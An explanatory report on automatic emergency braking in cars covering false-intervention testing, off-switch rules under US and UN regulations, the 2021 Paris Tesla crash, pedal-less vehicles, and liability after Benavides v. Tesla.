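|---|---|
| Fewer than one false intervention per million km | 3 million km |
| Fewer than 5% of emergencies missed | 59 emergencies |
| More than 99% of drivers can control a fault | 299 drivers |
| Fewer than one dangerous failure of a train's computer per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

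Missed interventions are much harder to count than false ones. The invented fleet described earlier met one real emergency per million km, so it would have to drive 59 million km to meet 59 of them. Carmakers therefore test for missed interventions mainly on tracks and in simulations, where they can create emergencies. Showing controllability takes over three times as many drivers as took part in the racing study, the largest of the simulator experiments. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, so nobody can show by driving that a train's computer meets its target. Its makers have to argue from the design, and that argument is convincing only if the design is simple enough to check.

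A system that only just meets the target is unlikely to drive three million km without a false intervention. If the true rate is one per two million km, the chance of completing that distance without one is only 22%, and at one per 10 million km it is still only 74%. One false intervention does not disprove the claim, but it raises the distance needed to support it to about 4.7 million km.

The kilometres also have to resemble the driving that customers will do. Three million km on quiet motorways provide little evidence about intersections, and driving past the same bridge 1,000 times is not 1,000 independent tests. Betschinske and Peters's program made no interventions in almost 36,000 km of motorway recordings. By the same rule, this shows only that its intervention rate on those motorways was probably below one per 12,000 km.

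When a relevant part of the software changes, such as the way it recognises pedestrians, the count of test kilometres starts again, because the earlier ones were driven with a different program. A new radio menu would not restart the count. Tesla's 2021 recall for false braking followed a software update. A test fleet of 100 cars, each covering 500 km a day, would need at least 60 days to test each relevant change.

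Carmakers can do this faster with their customers' cars. A million cars that each travel 15,000 km a year cover three million km in under two hours. The new software can run in the background without access to the brakes and record when it would have used them. This also makes some false interventions easier to identify. If the software would have braked but neither the driver nor the car did, and no crash followed, the braking would have been unnecessary. If the driver did brake, someone still has to work out what would have happened without braking. Background tests also cannot show how the driver or the traffic behind would react to the software's braking.

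Limiting the layer's authority reduces the test distance needed. Suppose a regulator accepted one brief, light false braking per 100,000 km, but only one false emergency stop per 10 million km. The carmaker would need 300,000 km without a false braking to justify light braking, and 30 million km without a false emergency stop to justify full braking. It could release an update with light braking first, then allow full braking once the cars had driven far enough with it running in the background. Until then, the cars would have less protection in a real emergency.

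## Off switches, vehicles without pedals, and who answers for a crash

Testing cannot eliminate false interventions, and a driver who has experienced one may want to turn the system off. The Michigan driver whose Subaru braked in an intersection turned it off for good right afterwards. A car that complied with the new US rule would have no switch for doing this.

### What a driver may switch off

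The US rule, FMVSS 127, bars carmakers from fitting a control that puts AEB into a mode that no longer meets the standard. The eCFR text makes an exception for vehicles owned by a police force, which may have a secure off control, presumably because officers sometimes have to push another vehicle on purpose. Ambulance services get no such exception. In any car, AEB may shut down when the driver selects tow mode or low-range four-wheel drive (slow gearing for rough ground), or when another system that would interfere with it is active. AEB must come back on at the next start unless the driver has left the car in low range.

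Carmakers petitioned for a manual off switch because automatic braking is pointless or harmful in some legitimate uses of a car, and because they expected the stricter tests to cause more false interventions. NHTSA refused, saying the rule already addressed their concerns. That is largely true for special uses. Towing and off-road driving have their own exceptions, and a car wash is no problem because AEB doesn't have to work below 10 km/h. But these exceptions don't help an owner whose car keeps braking for shadows.

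Most owners would still be wrong to switch AEB off. In the invented fleet described earlier, AEB prevents about 24 times as much harm as its false interventions cause, and some of the people it protects are outside the car, such as pedestrians. But that ratio is a fleet average, and one car with a misaligned radar may be far worse. The break-even rate given earlier is one false intervention per 21,000 km, or about one every 17 months for someone who drives 15,000 km a year. The US rule requires the car to detect malfunctions and light a warning lamp, but the lamp helps only if the car detects the fault.

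UN Regulation 152 permits a switch but makes it awkward to use. The original text from UNECE compares with the US rule as follows:

| | US rule | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Banned, except in police vehicles | Allowed, but it must take at least two deliberate actions and cannot work above 10 km/h |
| Automatic shutdown | In low range, in tow mode, or when a conflicting system is active | In situations the carmaker lists for the testing body, such as off-road use, being towed or a car wash |
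| At the next start | Back on, except in low range | Back on |
| Driver's right to interrupt braking | Not specified | Required |
| Accelerator during the track test | Released within half a second of the warning | Left where it was |

If a car keeps intervening wrongly on a motorway, a driver under the UN rules has to override each intervention until the car has slowed enough to use the switch. Under the US rule, the driver has no switch, and the rule does not guarantee an override, although carmakers usually provide one.

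The last row may matter more than the switch. The driver in the US test lifts off the accelerator, so a car could pass even if a foot resting on the pedal would cancel its AEB. In the truck logs and the Bosch simulator study, many drivers kept pressing the accelerator through a real emergency. The UN test allows no change to the controls apart from small steering corrections, so the car has to brake while the driver is still pressing the accelerator.

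Switching off stability control can also disable AEB. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) describes an April 2026 proposal that would require at least two deliberate actions in that case too.

### Speeding and drunk driving

The same question arises for systems that restrain a driver before any emergency. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024. The system reads the speed limit from signs or a map and alerts the driver when the car exceeds it. Carmakers may use a sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back or a cut in engine power. The driver must always be able to exceed the limit, for instance by pressing the accelerator harder, and to switch the system off until the car is next started.

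That makes it a soft limit by law, which suits a system that will sometimes read the wrong sign. A car that picks up the 50 km/h limit of a slip road while travelling on the motorway annoys its driver but doesn't slow to 50 in front of a lorry. But the system won't stop a driver who is determined to speed.

In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, the US Congress set a stricter limit for drunk drivers by directing NHTSA to require technology that passively detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits the car's operation. The final rule was due in November 2024, but by then NHTSA had published only an advance notice asking for information, in January of that year.

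Opponents call the technology a "kill switch" and warn that the government could use it to stop people's cars. In November 2023 the House voted 229 to 201 against an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, to defund the mandate. The Act does not call for remote control or a link to the police, so the objection is wrong about what Congress required. The worry about data is stronger, because the Act sets no rules for what carmakers may do with the information such a system collects.

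False detections are a better objection. Suppose drivers are over the alcohol limit on 0.5% of trips, and the system catches 95% of drunk drivers and wrongly stops 0.1% of sober ones. In a million trips, it would stop 4,750 drunk drivers and 995 sober ones. Even with that accuracy, a sober person who makes 1,000 trips a year would be stopped about once a year, perhaps on the way to a hospital.

This problem is somewhat smaller when the system acts before the car moves. A parked car is already in a safe state, so refusing to start it is much less dangerous than braking it by mistake on a motorway. But the law also covers drivers whose impairment shows only once they are moving, and intervening then would involve all the difficulties of stopping a car in traffic.

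### The crash in Paris

France has had to consider whether a driver should be able to cancel AEB. *Paris 13th*, an English summary by BEA-TT, the French land-transport accident investigator, describes a crash on 11 December 2021. A man was driving a Tesla up the Avenue d'Ivry without Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when the car braked sharply for no obstacle he could identify. He pressed the accelerator, which cancelled the braking. The car sped up, and he kept his foot down, believing he was pressing the brake. He steered into a cycle lane, killed a cyclist at 118 km/h and hit street furniture at 140 km/h. About 20 people were injured.

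The car's log shows that AEB was active for 0.29 s, according to the full report by BEA-TT. The accelerator had been about a quarter of the way down, and the next readings were 96% and 100%. The driver noticed neither a warning light nor the brief sound, which only a passenger heard. Investigators think he mistook the braking for the ordinary slowing of an electric car when the driver eases off the accelerator, and pressed harder to keep the car from stopping. They judged an electrical fault in the pedal sensors improbable, partly because the recorded values varied in ways that such a fault would not produce.

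BEA-TT concluded that the car would have stopped if the driver had not been able to interrupt AEB. It recommended that Tesla no longer let the accelerator cancel AEB, and that the French government seek a change to Regulation 152 so that drivers could not interrupt emergency braking at all. It argued that AEB should act only when a collision is a fraction of a second away, while a driver needs about a second to detect, identify, decide and act. Accelerating is also an odd way to avoid an obstacle, so steering or braking would make more sense as an override if drivers are to keep one.

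Tesla (2025) replied that the change would make cars less safe, because a driver whose car braked falsely could do nothing to avoid being hit from behind, which might be fatal above 70 km/h. It added that a car without an override would breach Regulation 152. DGEC (2025), the ministry department responsible for vehicle rules, also rejected the recommendation, saying that AEB must not stop a driver from controlling the car through conscious actions. It proposed instead to define the driver's "awareness" more precisely, and to require that the driver be aware of both the emergency and the automatic braking.

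Both replies hold for fast roads, but neither addresses the Paris case. The car's speed had fallen to about 8 km/h when the braking ended. At 20 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 0.7 s and less than 2 m, and a needless stop like this rarely hurts anyone. A rule could therefore let the car override the accelerator at low speed but not at high speed. A driver trapped on a level crossing would need a separate way to make the car move, as with pedal-error control.

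DGEC's own remedy is hard to build. The press in Paris looked just like a deliberate kick-down, so a stricter threshold for pedal travel would not have excluded it. Timing is a better clue, because nobody can recognise an automatic intervention and decide to refuse it within 0.29 s. A car could therefore ignore any press in the first second. At motorway speed, a second of false braking would slow the car by 29 km/h, which is another reason to apply the delay only at low speed.

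### Revising Regulation 152

France took this crash to the UN working party in September 2025 and asked it to deal with braking that should not happen. OICA replied in the UNECE discussion that drivers can suppress unwanted braking with the accelerator. That is true, but pressing the accelerator is also how the Paris crash began. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025) records that Germany asked at the same session for stronger systems, including ones that detect pedestrians at night, which would mean more braking.

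In January 2026 a group was set up to revise the regulation on automatic emergency braking, on a proposal from Germany and Japan. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) reports that the United States and China supported the idea and that an industry representative warned that wider tests could increase false interventions. Canada had found that the colour of a pedestrian's clothes affected performance, which was best with a black shirt and blue trousers.

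The group's tasks lean towards Germany's request. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* (2026), the group is to draft requirements covering pedestrians at night, but only to investigate whether rules against false interventions are feasible. The summary does not list the driver's override as a task.

Data presented at the first meeting suggest that it belongs there. Finnish investigators examined 75 fatal crashes involving cars with AEB between 2018 and 2023. AEB had begun to brake in only two, and in eight the driver's input had prevented it from acting. The sample excludes crashes that AEB prevented, so the two cases are weak evidence of how well it works. But the eight show that the override has a drawback on real roads, although the summary does not distinguish drivers who meant to override AEB from those who merely had a foot on a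 pedal.

Progress since then has been modest. In June, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Australia withdrew a proposal to drop the condition that some warnings come 0.8 s before braking, after others raised safety concerns. At a meeting in Tokyo on 2–4 November 2026, the group agreed that night tests with pedestrians were a priority. According to notes summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the new version is due to enter into force in September 2028, followed by a transition of two to three years. That date looks optimistic, because under the earlier work plan the group would only submit its formal text that month.

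### Taking the driver out

The disputes so far all involve a car that two parties can command. A self-driving car with no pedals would end most of them, because nobody in it could floor the wrong pedal, fight a correct intervention or be startled into cancelling one. The Paris crash could not have happened the way it did in such a car. This design also satisfies Billings's principle that responsibility requires authority, since the company that controls the car can answer for it.

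US rules have required vehicles to have a brake that a person can operate. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed removing the requirement for hand or foot brakes in vehicles that no human will ever drive, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026). These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance as others, and automated vehicles that keep manual controls would remain under the existing rules.

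The proposal ensures that the car can stop when its software commands it to, but not that the software gives the command at the right time. NHTSA is developing separate requirements for that, and meanwhile relies on its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls. Removing the driver also removes the person who might have noticed that the software was wrong. A phantom obstacle would still stop the car, and nobody inside could make it keep going. Two commands can also still conflict, because a self-driving car may have its own protective layer that has to decide when to overrule the main driving program.

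Passengers should keep some control, but they cannot have the same control as a driver. A passenger may be a child, drunk or newly awake, and has not been watching the road. A pedal that stops the car at once would let a passenger stop it in a live lane, which was the worst manoeuvre in Karakaya's experiment. Railways have dealt with a similar problem, and on many trains the passenger alarm alerts the driver, who can delay the stop until the train is out of a tunnel.

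A car could treat a passenger's command in the same way, as a request to reach the nearest safe place and stop there. Passengers could use a second, more deliberate action to stop the car immediately if there is smoke or a medical emergency. Once the car has stopped, passengers should be able to override the software and open the doors. A harder case is a car that has stopped when it should move, for example because someone is standing in front of it to threaten the people inside. Without pedals, passengers cannot drive away and have to rely on the software or on a remote operator, who will need time to understand the scene.

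This view is of little use to owners of ordinary cars. Most cars sold this year have pedals and will be on the road well into the 2040s, so rules for sharing authority will matter for decades even if driverless cars succeed.

### Who answers for a crash

Liability law affects how these systems behave, because a carmaker that pays for one kind of error more often than another has a reason to adjust the point at which the system intervenes. A driver is generally liable for careless driving. A carmaker is liable for a defective product, and the defect can be a poor design or an inadequate warning as well as a faulty part. In the United States, meeting a federal safety standard does not by itself protect a carmaker from such a claim. Many courts can also divide responsibility by percentage.

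When a driver overrides the machine, the carmaker's natural defence is that the driver chose to. *Benavides v. Tesla* tested that defence. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that on 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot was on, but McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode its control of the car's speed.

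Tesla blamed the driver. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensatory damages are Tesla's 33% share of a total loss of about $129 million.

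Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to reverse the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the reduced amount would be about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, argues that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

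One jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and Autopilot provides continuous assistance, unlike AEB. Still, the case shows that a driver who overrides the system need not bear all the blame. McGee's pressure on the accelerator counted as a command, even though he was looking for his phone. A carmaker decides whether its software treats such pressure as a refusal of the system's intervention, and a jury may consider whether that design was reasonable.

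When an automated system brakes wrongly, the claim against the carmaker looks simpler because nobody in the car chose to brake, but it is hard to prove. If a car stops for no reason and the vehicle behind hits it, courts in many US states presume that the following driver was careless. To rebut that presumption, the following driver needs evidence that the car in front braked automatically and unnecessarily.

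The recorder that UN rules require may not hold such evidence. According to BEA-TT, it saves only the 5 s before an impact and samples many values twice a second. An intervention as short as the one in Paris would have a 42% chance of falling between two samples. The Paris intervention also came about 20 s before the final impact, so investigators depended on Tesla's log, which had gaps because the car stored some values only when they changed. BEA-TT wants at least 30 s at ten samples a second. It cites a US estimate that extending the recording to 20 s at that rate would add $0.003 of memory per car. DGEC supports longer recordings and more frequent sampling, while Tesla considers ten samples a second reasonable but wants one rule for all carmakers.

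The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give claimants some help. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and lets a court presume a defect if the company fails to produce relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.

When the machine stays silent, the carmaker is best placed to blame someone else. The driver also failed to brake, and owner's manuals warn that AEB may not work. This can distort the trigger. Let *s* be the share of the loss from a missed intervention that the carmaker pays, and suppose it pays for false interventions in full. The earlier rule for when braking is worthwhile then becomes, from the carmaker's side:

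*p* > *L*_false / (*L*_false + *s* × *L*_missed)

At the earlier 50-to-1 ratio of harm, braking is best overall when the probability of a crash is above about 2%. A carmaker that pays 33% of the losses from missed interventions minimizes its own losses by waiting until the probability reaches 5.7%, and one that pays 10% by waiting until it reaches 17%. Punitive damages can reverse this incentive to wait. Tesla's whole bill in *Benavides* is nearly twice the total loss, which would lower the threshold to about 1%. But few missed interventions reach a jury, and false ones also lead to recalls and complaints, so the usual incentive is probably to brake late.

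A company that runs cars without pedals has no driver to share the costs with, so it would pay for both kinds of error. Its threshold would therefore be much closer to the one that is best for everyone on the road.
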